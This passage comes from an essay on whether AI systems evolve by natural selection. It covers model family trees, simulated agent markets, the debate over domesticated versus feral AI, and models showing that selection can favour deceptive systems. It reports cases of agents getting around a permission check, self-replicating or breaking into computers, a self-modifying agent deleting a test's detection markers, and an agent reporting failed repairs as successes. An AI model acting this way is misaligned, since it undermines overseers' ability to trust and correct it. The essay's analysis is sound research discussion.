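Hendrycks's prediction combines two of these successes. Selfish traits have to be passed on through weights, recipes or text, while AI displaces people when the practice of relying on it spreads. Either can happen without the other. If banks stopped reviewing loans by hand but bought a different company's model every year, people would lose the work even though no line of models lasted. A deceptive trait could also spread among models that people use only for games. To connect the two, Hendrycks would need evidence that the traits that help AI systems multiply also lead people to let those systems make more decisions.

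## Do today's AI systems vary, inherit and multiply at different rates?

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and change. Many developers record which model they started from, so researchers can reconstruct lines of descent. Other researchers have bred small populations of AI agents in artificial markets and games. There is much less evidence about the models behind products such as ChatGPT, because their developers keep the weights private.

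### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models. They built family trees from labels in which developers name the parent model and say how they changed it. A developer may have fine-tuned the parent, merged it with another model, added an adapter (a small extra file, such as LoRA produces), or quantized it (stored its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines).

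One family tree starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Granite had eighteen children, thirteen of them quantized copies and five fine-tuned models. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children. In other trees, some lines are almost 40 generations long.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the descriptive records of fine-tuned models and their relatives. These records list details such as a model's licence, languages and task. Two records scored as similar if they shared many terms, and rare terms counted for more. Records from the same family were much more alike than those of models picked at random, so they meet Lewontin's 1985 requirement for inheritance.

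But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. If a record has 100 terms and each child randomly replaces 15 of them, a child shares 85 terms with its parent, but two siblings share about 72. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way.

The changes did have consistent directions:

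| Trait | Change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Different in 15% of cases, usually less restrictive |
| Task | Different in 23% of cases, for example from translation to general text generation |
| Languages | Fewer, with a shift towards English only |
| Documentation | About half as long, and more often written by software |

Laufer and colleagues found an order for the twenty most common licences that 84 per cent of licence changes followed. The licence for Google's Gemma models restricts how people may use them, but many developers replaced it with one that has no such restrictions. Some of these changes may have violated the original licence.

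### Do these trends show selection?

Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving in response to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. But their evidence concerns changes between a parent model and its child, which fall under the transmission term of the Price equation. To find selection for permissive licences, they would have to show that models with such licences have more descendants. Permissive licences could become common even if models with them have fewer descendants than average, if enough developers switch to them when they publish a derivative.

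The pattern looks more like attraction in Sperber's sense. Developers who start from different models end up with similar records because they use the same tools and serve similar users. In about 30 per cent of derivative models, the documentation includes a phrase such as "automatically generated", inserted by training software. Sibling models whose developers used the same software will therefore have similar records, whatever they inherited. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that if several descendants of a model share a safety failure, they may have inherited the fault or acquired it separately from a common cause, and that only tracing how the fault reached each model can settle which.

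A record is also only a description, so a developer who changes the language label from twenty languages to English may not have removed the other nineteen from the model. The weights show much closer inheritance. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a program that compares samples of two models' weights. On a scale where 1 means the weights point in the same direction, a quantized copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 15 models, the program identified the right parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates.

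Such programs matter because more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no recorded parent. The program can also estimate the proportions of each model in a merger. But it cannot detect distillation, so even family trees built from weights miss one of the main ways a company can copy a rival's model.

### Which families multiply fastest?

Models differ greatly in how many descendants they have. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading open language models and counted the new models that developers built on them each month. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 1 per cent of these new models in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. The share built on Meta's Llama models peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent.

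The ratio of Qwen derivatives to all others rose about 220-fold in those 25 months, or roughly 24 per cent a month. The cause of this difference in reproduction is uncertain. Qwen's models performed well, but Alibaba also published them in many sizes. The Qwen3 series alone has 66 models, many small enough to run on cheap equipment. Meta published few new models in the last year of the study. Some of Qwen's success is therefore due to the number of models Alibaba published rather than the quality of each one.

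Measuring fitness by use gives a different ranking. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, reports how much text each of its ten most-used open models handles in a month. In January 2026, DeepSeek led with 31 per cent of that text, followed by Xiaomi with 27 per cent, although Qwen had far more derivatives and downloads. Developers who want a small model to fine-tune select for different things than customers who want a powerful model to use. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because automated tests download small models repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and run thousands of copies.

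A trait can also become common because a few early models happened to have it and left many descendants, which biologists call a founder effect. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used Laufer and colleagues' data to study models that can read both images and text. Of the models fine-tuned from a parent with this ability, 65.9 per cent were labelled as having it too, compared with 0.2 per cent of those fine-tuned from a text-only parent. If the ability counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the difference between these rates gives a heritability of about 0.66.

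Models that read images became much more common among the major families in 2024 and 2025, but developers rarely produced them by converting a text-only model. About 60 per cent had no recorded parent, and most of the others descended from models that could already read images. One parent accounted for 28 per cent of the fine-tuning links between such models, and the top three for 49 per cent. Cebrian concludes that the trait entered through rare founders and then spread among their descendants. This is good evidence of inheritance, but it doesn't explain why those founders had so many descendants. Developers may have chosen them for their ability to read images, or because they were available early or came from a well-known company.

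### Many derivatives, few long lines

The number of models on Hugging Face suggests a vast evolving population, but most of them leave no recorded descendants. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, examined 2.56 million records up to February 2026 and found usable parent–child links for about 685,000 models. These included 61,386 base models, with roughly ten derivatives for each:

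| Kind of derivative | Number |
|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuned models | 243,502 |
| Quantized copies | 124,908 |
| Merged models | 14,455 |

The distribution behind this average is very uneven. A small minority of models have most of the derivatives, and 44 per cent of all linked models belong to a single connected network. The figure of 61,386 probably overstates the number of independent starting points, since some of these base models may have unrecorded parents.

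Only 29,286 models, about one derivative in twenty, had both a recorded parent and a recorded child, so the great majority of lines stop after a single step. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found a similar pattern in downloads, only 7 per cent of which went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation.

Wei and colleagues also asked whether developers build on a new derivative or go back to its parent. For each derivative, they looked at the models that appeared in the following 90 days and calculated

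MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

where X is the number built on the derivative alone, Z the number built on its parent alone, and Y the number built on both. If three new models use only the derivative, two use only the parent and one uses both, the index is (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. The average across all 29,286 models was −0.53, and the most common values were close to −1, which means that nearly everyone went back to the parent.

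The index penalizes the children of popular models. If a derivative gains five children while its parent gains 500 others, the derivative scores −0.98, although most models never have as many as five. The result is still relevant to whether improvements accumulate, because if developers keep returning to the same base model, it acts as a fixed baseline for its derivatives.

Base models improve because companies replace them with new ones. Alibaba's engineers replaced Qwen2 with Qwen3, for example, but Wei and colleagues note that Hugging Face does not record such a step as descent. The most important improvements are therefore passed on through the training recipes, data and staff of a few companies, and the public family trees mostly show what other developers made from the released models.

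### A market of twenty agents

Observation alone can rarely show why one model leaves more descendants than another, but experimenters can set the rules of success in advance. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions for payment. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, which were also the only thing new agents inherited.

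Each run lasted 25 rounds and worked as follows:

1. The researchers had the model rewrite one short starting prompt in twenty different ways, and gave each agent one version and 1,000 units of money.
2. In each round, every agent received the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers, and earned 100 units for any answer.
3. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote.
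4. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population.
5. For each bankrupt agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite its prompt for a new agent.

Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the rules. The agents also had no access to their own results and no memory of earlier rounds. No agent could therefore have worked out a strategy for staying in business, so any adaptation had to come from selection among the prompts.

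Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version with no money. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. This control was necessary because a language model that rewrites prompts may tend to make them longer or more careful, and that tendency could change the population without any selection. The averages over ten runs of each version were:

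| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral version | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The rules created strong selection in both markets. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. An agent with the average starting accuracy lost 215 units a round and went bankrupt in about five rounds. In the token market, an agent that wrote the average 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and lasted about as long.

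The rise in accuracy in the neutral version was not statistically significant, so with only ten runs it could easily be due to chance. It is still large enough to matter, because if rewriting tends to make prompts more careful, some of the accuracy market's gain came from rewriting rather than selection. Accuracy in that market ended 27 percentage points above the neutral version, a difference about half the size of the market's total gain. Selection had a clearer effect in the token market, where accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral version. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, but they could not distinguish the fourth, the rise in token use in the accuracy market, from the neutral result.

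### Why accuracy collapsed when nobody priced it

Accuracy fell in the token market because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, not because the market rewarded wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as high in the neutral version, so it came from how the model works, not from the markets. A language model is better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, and the token market favoured prompts that told agents to answer at once, such as one that began "You are a silent calculator".

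Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. They make selection harder to control, because a buyer who rewards one trait may also change another that nobody is measuring. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link that researchers already understood, but a company that selects for low cost or high customer satisfaction may not know which other traits come with it. The market in their study, however, paid for any answer, right or wrong. Customers who checked the sums would soon have stopped paying, so the result applies best to work whose quality buyers cannot easily judge.

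The family trees of the prompts give separate evidence of selection. Of the twenty original lineages, an average of 5.1 survived to the end of a run in the accuracy market, 1.3 in the token market and 6.7 in the neutral version. The token market and the neutral version are easy to compare because both replaced about two agents a round. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. The accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round because accurate agents rarely went bankrupt, and this slower turnover helps explain why more lineages survived there than in the token market.

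The low turnover also limits what the experiment shows about cumulative selection. An average run of the accuracy market replaced about 19 agents, fewer than the 20 in the population. A capable language model can turn a plain prompt into a good one in one or two rewrites, so the result may come more from sorting than from a long series of small improvements. Comparing the final prompts with the best of the original twenty would help distinguish these explanations, but Pilgrim and colleagues do not make that comparison.

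Their experiment meets Lewontin's conditions by design. They decided that bankrupt agents would disappear and that profitable ones would supply the next prompts, and they used one model and one kind of problem. The experiment shows that these conditions are enough to change a population of AI agents quickly and in an unwanted direction, but not how often real markets resemble them.

### An earlier experiment without a control

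The neutral version addresses a problem in earlier work. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), populations of twelve agents played a game in which each agent in turn could give some of its resources to another, which received double the amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but an individual does better by keeping its own resources and accepting gifts. After twelve rounds, the richest six agents went on to the next generation, joined by six new agents that saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

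Over ten generations, cooperation increased on average among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined among those that used GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase among those that used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Cooperation took hold in three of Claude's five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its resources in those runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern suggests that chance differences among the founders can affect how cooperative a small population becomes.

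Selection may have caused the increase in cooperation, since generous agents could do well if others rewarded them. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may instead have shifted the strategies in its own preferred direction when it rewrote them. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they cannot rule this out. Running the experiment with randomly chosen survivors would have helped separate the two explanations.

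Their agents also knew the aim of the game and that the best half would survive, so they could reason about how to win. This makes them more like managers who study successful rivals and then adjust what they copy. AI agents that can read one another's instructions could realistically behave this way, but it makes the effect of selection harder to isolate.

### Who decides when a commercial model starts and stops?

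No one can download the weights of the leading commercial models, so their developers control both "birth" and "death". OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026 after running its own safety tests and collecting feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Customers had some influence before the release, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model to the public.

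OpenAI also sets the dates on which models leave its products. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reports that the company gave ninety days' notice before removing o3 from ChatGPT and thirty before removing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026) announced on 31 July that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex, the company's coding agent, on 31 August for customers who sign in with a ChatGPT account, and named GPT-5.6 Terra as its replacement. GPT-5.4 survived in another environment, OpenAI's programming interface, where customers could still use it.

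Retiring a model counts as selection if the model's traits affect the decision, for example if the company keeps the models that customers use most or that cost least to run. If the company replaces every model after a set time, retirement is closer to death from old age, and evolution depends on which models contribute to the next generation. Both traits and age may affect the decision. A company has only a handful of models on sale, so a few retirements cannot show which traits it tends to keep.

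The developer can also change a model's success without changing the model. The day before it announced the end of GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent. If customers use Luna more as a result, OpenAI will run more copies of it with the same weights. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, Luna's success depends partly on its price, which is not intrinsic to it.

A customer's instructions can outlast a retired model. OpenAI told customers to update any custom agents and scheduled tasks that used GPT-5.4, so the same instructions can continue with a new model. Such text may have a longer continuous lineage than the weights that carry it out.

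### Scoring today's systems on five properties

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI system, together with the software around it, forms a working evolutionary loop. They list five properties to assess but offer no data or scoring scale. The evidence above supports rough grades, which differ between models that anyone can download and models that companies keep private:

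| Property | Models that anyone can download | Models that companies keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | High with human help, low without it | High, but the company starts and stops the copies |
| Heritable persistence | High for weights, lower for recorded traits | High for saved prompts and memory, uncertain between successive models |
| Variation | High in number, mostly small changes to a few bases | Low among released models, high among customers' prompts |
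| Selection pressure | Strong differences between families, with uncertain causes | Strong, but it works through the developer's decisions |
| Environmental access | Depends on the software that runs the model | High for agents that can run commands and use online services |

High grades in separate systems do not make those systems one evolving population. A model with thousands of derivatives may have no internet access, and an agent with wide access may save nothing for its successors. Gong and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One completes its task and keeps no record. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill and receives a high score for its work, and developers later train a new model on its results. Only in the second case can the unsafe behaviour persist and spread.

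The case for both kinds of model is weakest on replication without human help. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that success rates in its tests of the skills needed for self-replication had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. The tests were simplified, however, and the institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. A system that cannot copy itself may still spread widely because people readily copy models, but their choices then remain part of the process. Whether those choices change which traits become more common is a separate dispute.

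Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, adapters and merged models. They would also forbid agents from obtaining cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and require that developers be able to revoke any variant. A company could apply these rules to agents on its own machines, but they would be much harder to apply to open models, most of which have no recorded parent. Software can recover some of the missing records by comparing weights, but it cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

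## Does human control over copying prevent selection for selfish AI?

People make nearly all the copies of today's AI systems, so they could prevent the selection for selfish AI that Hendrycks predicts by refusing to copy any AI that behaves badly. This works only if they notice the bad behaviour and mind it enough to give up what the AI does well.

### What dog breeding shows

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, argues that Lewontin's conditions leave open where variation comes from and who or what determines which variants reproduce. Dogs met all three conditions while people were domesticating them. They differed in temperament, puppies took after their parents, and temperament affected how many puppies a dog had. But the breeders of many kinds of dog wanted meek, obedient animals. They killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so these dogs left fewer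 descendants, even though aggression can help a wild animal win food.

In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between artificial and natural selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions. Brandon agrees too, and *The causes of COVID-19* quotes him calling artificial selection a type of natural selection.

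They object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of the term. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection acts on AI systems. He then predicts selfishness, which biologists expect from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. An instinct to survive and gather resources helps a wild animal leave offspring in almost any environment, but it helps a bred animal only if the breeder likes the results.

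The objection shows that selfishness doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions, because selection under those conditions can produce either a lapdog or a wolf. Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness would save the inference, but the conclusion would be much less alarming. Under that definition, even a cocker spaniel's charm nearly counts as selfish, because it leads people to breed more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich find it misleading to describe the charm this way, since the breeders' taste already explains it.

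Boudry and Friederich call an AI system domesticated if people control its reproduction, which means deciding which systems to develop, approve and release. Domestication comes in degrees. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies.

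An AI system would go feral if it began to copy itself without human supervision, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous if the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Selection could then produce systems that resist attempts to change them or switch them off. Most computer viruses do not evolve this way, because their copies do not vary.

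An AI that escaped human control might still avoid blind selection by planning its own successors. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect such planning to be blinder than selective breeding by humans. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that Darwinian competition would shape these systems, but the AIs' plans could still be bad for people.

### Traits that breeders never chose

People who control reproduction do not necessarily control which traits spread. *Grazing Allometry*, a study of three cattle breeds, explains that breeders who select strictly for milk or meat also change traits they ignore. If breeders don't select for efficient use of coarse fodder, cattle become worse at digesting it and adapt to richer feed.

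*Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment* describes white-footed mice kept in cages, where researchers decided which males and females to pair. In some populations they paired the mice at random, without trying to favour any trait. Over ten generations, the share of pairs that bred rose, and pairs bred sooner. The mice also performed more repetitive flips. Flipping accompanied reproductive success in the cages, although the researchers had taken it for a sign of poor adaptation. When they selected against flipping and gnawing, the flipping disappeared, but the mice reproduced less. One of the two selected populations stopped reproducing after nine generations.

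A caged mouse can still fail to breed, but a file of weights has no such influence over its own copying. Developers nevertheless face a similar difficulty, because selecting for one trait can bring another with it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, the researchers controlled every copy, and accuracy still collapsed when agents paid for each token but not for wrong answers.

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they value most without planning to change the breed. A company that keeps whichever model customers use most is practising unconscious selection. Flattery can spread this way even if nobody at the company wants it.

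Boudry and Friederich accept that engineers understand deep-learning systems poorly, but deny that this ignorance makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. They compare engineers with farmers who bred crops before anyone understood genetics and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. The comparison supports their view up to a point, because a farmer who falls ill will not plant that variety again. But if an AI's faults are hard to detect, people may go on copying a system that harms them.

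Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must make breeders careless. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to anticipate how it could fail. Air crashes are also public, and investigators can usually trace the cause, whereas a customer may never learn that an AI gave bad advice.

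### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. Boudry points out in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this is much like his own distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

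Müller and his co-authors are less confident than Boudry that human control will hold. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives one of their reasons, which is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps to escape it. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria, and pesticides on insects.

The comparison works only if some AI systems can already escape or are likely to acquire the ability. Bacteria are numerous enough to make this likely. If one bacterium in ten million is resistant to a drug, a billion bacteria will include about a hundred resistant ones. At the same rate, fifty AI models would have about a one in 200,000 chance of including one that could escape. The odds for AI may be much higher, however, because its variation need not be random. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*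 suggests that a language model could work out what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code to do it. Even so, an escape would affect later systems only if they inherited the ability.

Their other reason is that AI developers select for different traits than animal breeders do. Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without making them better at escaping, and have generally made them easier to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could also make a system better at deceiving people. This weakens the analogy with dogs, because a cleverer AI may be both more useful and harder to supervise, though how strongly the two are linked is an empirical question. A more capable system may also follow instructions better, and developers can select for that too.

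Boudry replied in a letter to the journal, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, report that he agreed uncontrolled evolution is dangerous but thought they had overstated how close it was. They answer that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can test a very complex AI only by its behaviour, which they call its phenotype, and such tests may miss a rare catastrophic failure.

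If a model fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, they can expect about ten disasters a day.

This explains how a dangerous fault could survive breeding, but not why selection would favour it. If faulty and sound models get the same test results, the fault can spread only by chance or alongside another trait that evaluators reward. Selection would favour the fault directly if it improved the test results, as deception might.

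In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that a selfish AI that understood how people were selecting among systems might hide its selfishness until it was safe to act. They reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. On a properly Darwinian account, successive systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

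Their charge of circularity is fair against accounts that start with a scheming AI, but deception can begin without a selfish goal. If one version of a coding agent happens to describe failed repairs as successes, customers who don't check may prefer it, and the developer may build the next version from it. Selection would then favour misleading reports even if the agent had no interest in its own survival. Müller and colleagues likewise argue that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or emerged from training.

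They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible. That scenario would also require the systems to produce varied descendants and keep them running while people tried to remove them.

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts fear the collapse of society. This rule is much stronger than the one they quote, which applies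 only to cost-effective measures.

They consider complete, centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems the most important measure. *Robot Evolution* proposes such control for robots, which could reproduce only in a central facility. Its operators would count the robots, test them before release and halt production in an emergency. This would be easier to enforce for machines that need a factory than for model files that anyone can copy.

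### When AIs design their own successors

A developer who approves every copy of an AI system may still not decide what the new systems are like. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a world in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each lineage receives.

In Harris's model, the possible programs form a branching tree. Q<sub>nm</sub> is the probability that program m proposes program n as its successor. The fitness of program m, written f<sub>m</sub>, is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. If y<sub>m</sub>(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then the amount of program n in the next generation is

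y<sub>n</sub>(t + 1) = Σ<sub>m</sub> Q<sub>nm</sub> f<sub>m</sub> y<sub>m</sub>(t)

where Σ means adding up over all the programs that might propose n. People control f but not Q. In standard models of biological evolution, mutations are small and a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. In Harris's tree, a successor can be completely different from its parent, and no line ever returns to an earlier program.

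Average fitness need not rise under these conditions. If each program proposes a single successor that is worse than itself, people can cut its funding but have nothing better to fund. A program's own performance may also matter less than the quality of the programs it designs. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If both start with one unit, A's line has 3 units after ten generations and B's has 512. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

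With two further assumptions, Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value that the starting program's descendants can reach. One is that fitness has an upper limit. The other, which he calls η-locking, is that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and produces only copies of itself.

Locked copies preserve the fitness a line has already reached. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 has a 10 per cent chance of producing a locked copy, and otherwise designs successors whose lines have a fitness of 1 forever. Locked copies make up 10 per cent of the first new generation, 64 per cent of the fifth and 98 per cent of the tenth. Under the weaker assumption that every program has a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can go up and down indefinitely.

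### A numerical example with two traits

A system's high fitness is good for people only if people reward the right things. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases a system's fitness beyond what its real capability contributes, selection will favour both capability and deception.

Suppose evaluators give a weak system 1 point and a strong one 2, and that a deceptive system tricks them into adding another point. They copy each system in proportion to its score, and every copy is perfect. The four types start in equal numbers:

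| Type | Score | Start | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and deceptive | 3 | 25% | 78.9% | 96.6% |
| Strong and honest | 2 | 25% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| Weak and deceptive | 2 | 25% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| Weak and honest | 1 | 25% | 0.3% | Less than 0.1% |

Deception spreads at the same rate as capability here, because each is worth one point. People control every copy and want only capable systems, but almost all the systems they end up with are deceptive.

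Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. If the evaluators in the example used a test that deception could not affect, 99.9 per cent of systems would be strong after ten generations, but half would still be deceptive, because the test would neither reward nor penalise deception.

Evaluators have to penalize deception to make it rarer. Suppose they detect and delete a fraction p of deceptive systems in each generation. Strong deceptive systems then multiply by 3(1 − p) and strong honest ones by 2, so deception declines among strong systems only if evaluators catch more than a third of the deceivers. Boudry and Friederich's confidence that designers will select against bad traits is therefore justified only if designers detect those traits often enough. If stronger systems are also better at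 hiding deception, the detection rate may fall as detection becomes more important.

All four types exist from the start in this example, so selection only changes how common each one is. Harris's theorem also covers designs that do not exist yet, if a chain of successors can reach them. But a design with both traits must be possible. If a system had to divide a fixed amount of effort between real work and deception, the highest-scoring one might only work or only deceive.

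Average results can also hide a disaster. Harris shows that if usefulness to people varies smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, the population's average usefulness settles at the level found at maximum fitness. This guarantee fails if a single program can do unlimited harm, because even a tiny share of such programs could outweigh everything else.

The model leaves out much of what would matter in practice. Harris notes that the AI systems in his model do not communicate, and do not change how they design successors in response to other systems or to people. The evaluators' criteria are fixed, so evaluators cannot improve their tests after a scandal. A company that retires old models however well they perform would violate the locking assumption. The theorems describe the very long run and do not estimate how many generations it takes to get there.

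### How fast could AI systems adapt?

The speed of adaptation affects how long people have to correct a bad criterion. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare three ways a population might adjust to a sudden change. Each individual in their model chooses one of two actions, and only one action produces offspring in a given generation. That action is the same for everyone, so a lineage that always makes the same choice eventually dies out. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds.

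In their main simulation, the probability that the first action succeeds rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a line that already chooses it 60 per cent of the time, while the rest choose it 40 per cent of the time. Lo and Zhao then let the population adapt in different ways:

- **Darwinian.** No line changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the better-suited line outgrows the other.
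- **Lamarckian.** Members of the other line also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. Each generation closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour.
- **Agent-directed.** Before learning, the other line also generates variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best one.

The table gives the average number of generations, over 200,000 simulations, that the population needed to eliminate most of the growth it was losing through unsuitable behaviour:

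| Kind of adaptation | To eliminate 99% of the loss | To eliminate 99.9% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow here mainly because the better-suited line starts out so rare. Making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations, by Lo and Zhao's formula. Rarity has little effect on the other two processes, in which the majority can improve without being replaced.

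With these numbers, inherited learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap in each generation. The assumption that every variant moves in the right direction also favours agent-directed adaptation, but engineers who redesign an AI system can easily make it worse. The results are in generations, so converting them into months requires knowing how long a generation takes.

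More search doesn't help if the evaluator has the wrong target. If the best share for the first action is 60 per cent but the evaluator favours variants closest to 55, the agents settle at 55 per cent, and more variants only get them there sooner. The rare line that chooses the action 60 per cent of the time will eventually replace them, but its advantage is now very small. By Lo and Zhao's formula for growth, it would take about 1,800 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to half of the population, compared with about 110 if the others had stayed at 40 per cent.

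Natural selection corrects the evaluator's mistake in this model because Lo and Zhao define the best behaviour as the one that makes a line grow fastest. Hendrycks argues that the AI systems that spread fastest may be the ones that harm people, so selection could make an evaluator's mistake worse. The finding about search applies in both cases, because searching faster for high scores does not fix a bad test.

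Lo and Zhao illustrate this problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One test checked whether agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. A descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims, without fixing the fault. Harris's objective criteria might stop an AI from charming its evaluators, but an AI can also score well on an automatic test by cheating.

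### Control over actions and control over copying

People can control an AI's copying without controlling everything it does. A company may keep the only copy of a model on its own machines while an agent using it deletes a customer's files. Conversely, a harmless model may exist in thousands of copies that nobody can recall. Only a loss of control over copying would make a population feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

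The unauthorized actions that AI agents took in 2026 are direct evidence of weak control over behaviour, not over copying. But an agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to copy its own files, so if developers cannot keep agents within the permissions they set, they have less reason to trust that copying will stay under human control.

Developers who want to select against a trait also have to control more than the model's weights. Withdrawing a deceptive model stops further copying of its weights, but a successor may still acquire the deception through a reused training recipe or subliminal learning, so developers would have to test each new model for it.

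## Would competition among firms and states push humans out of decisions?

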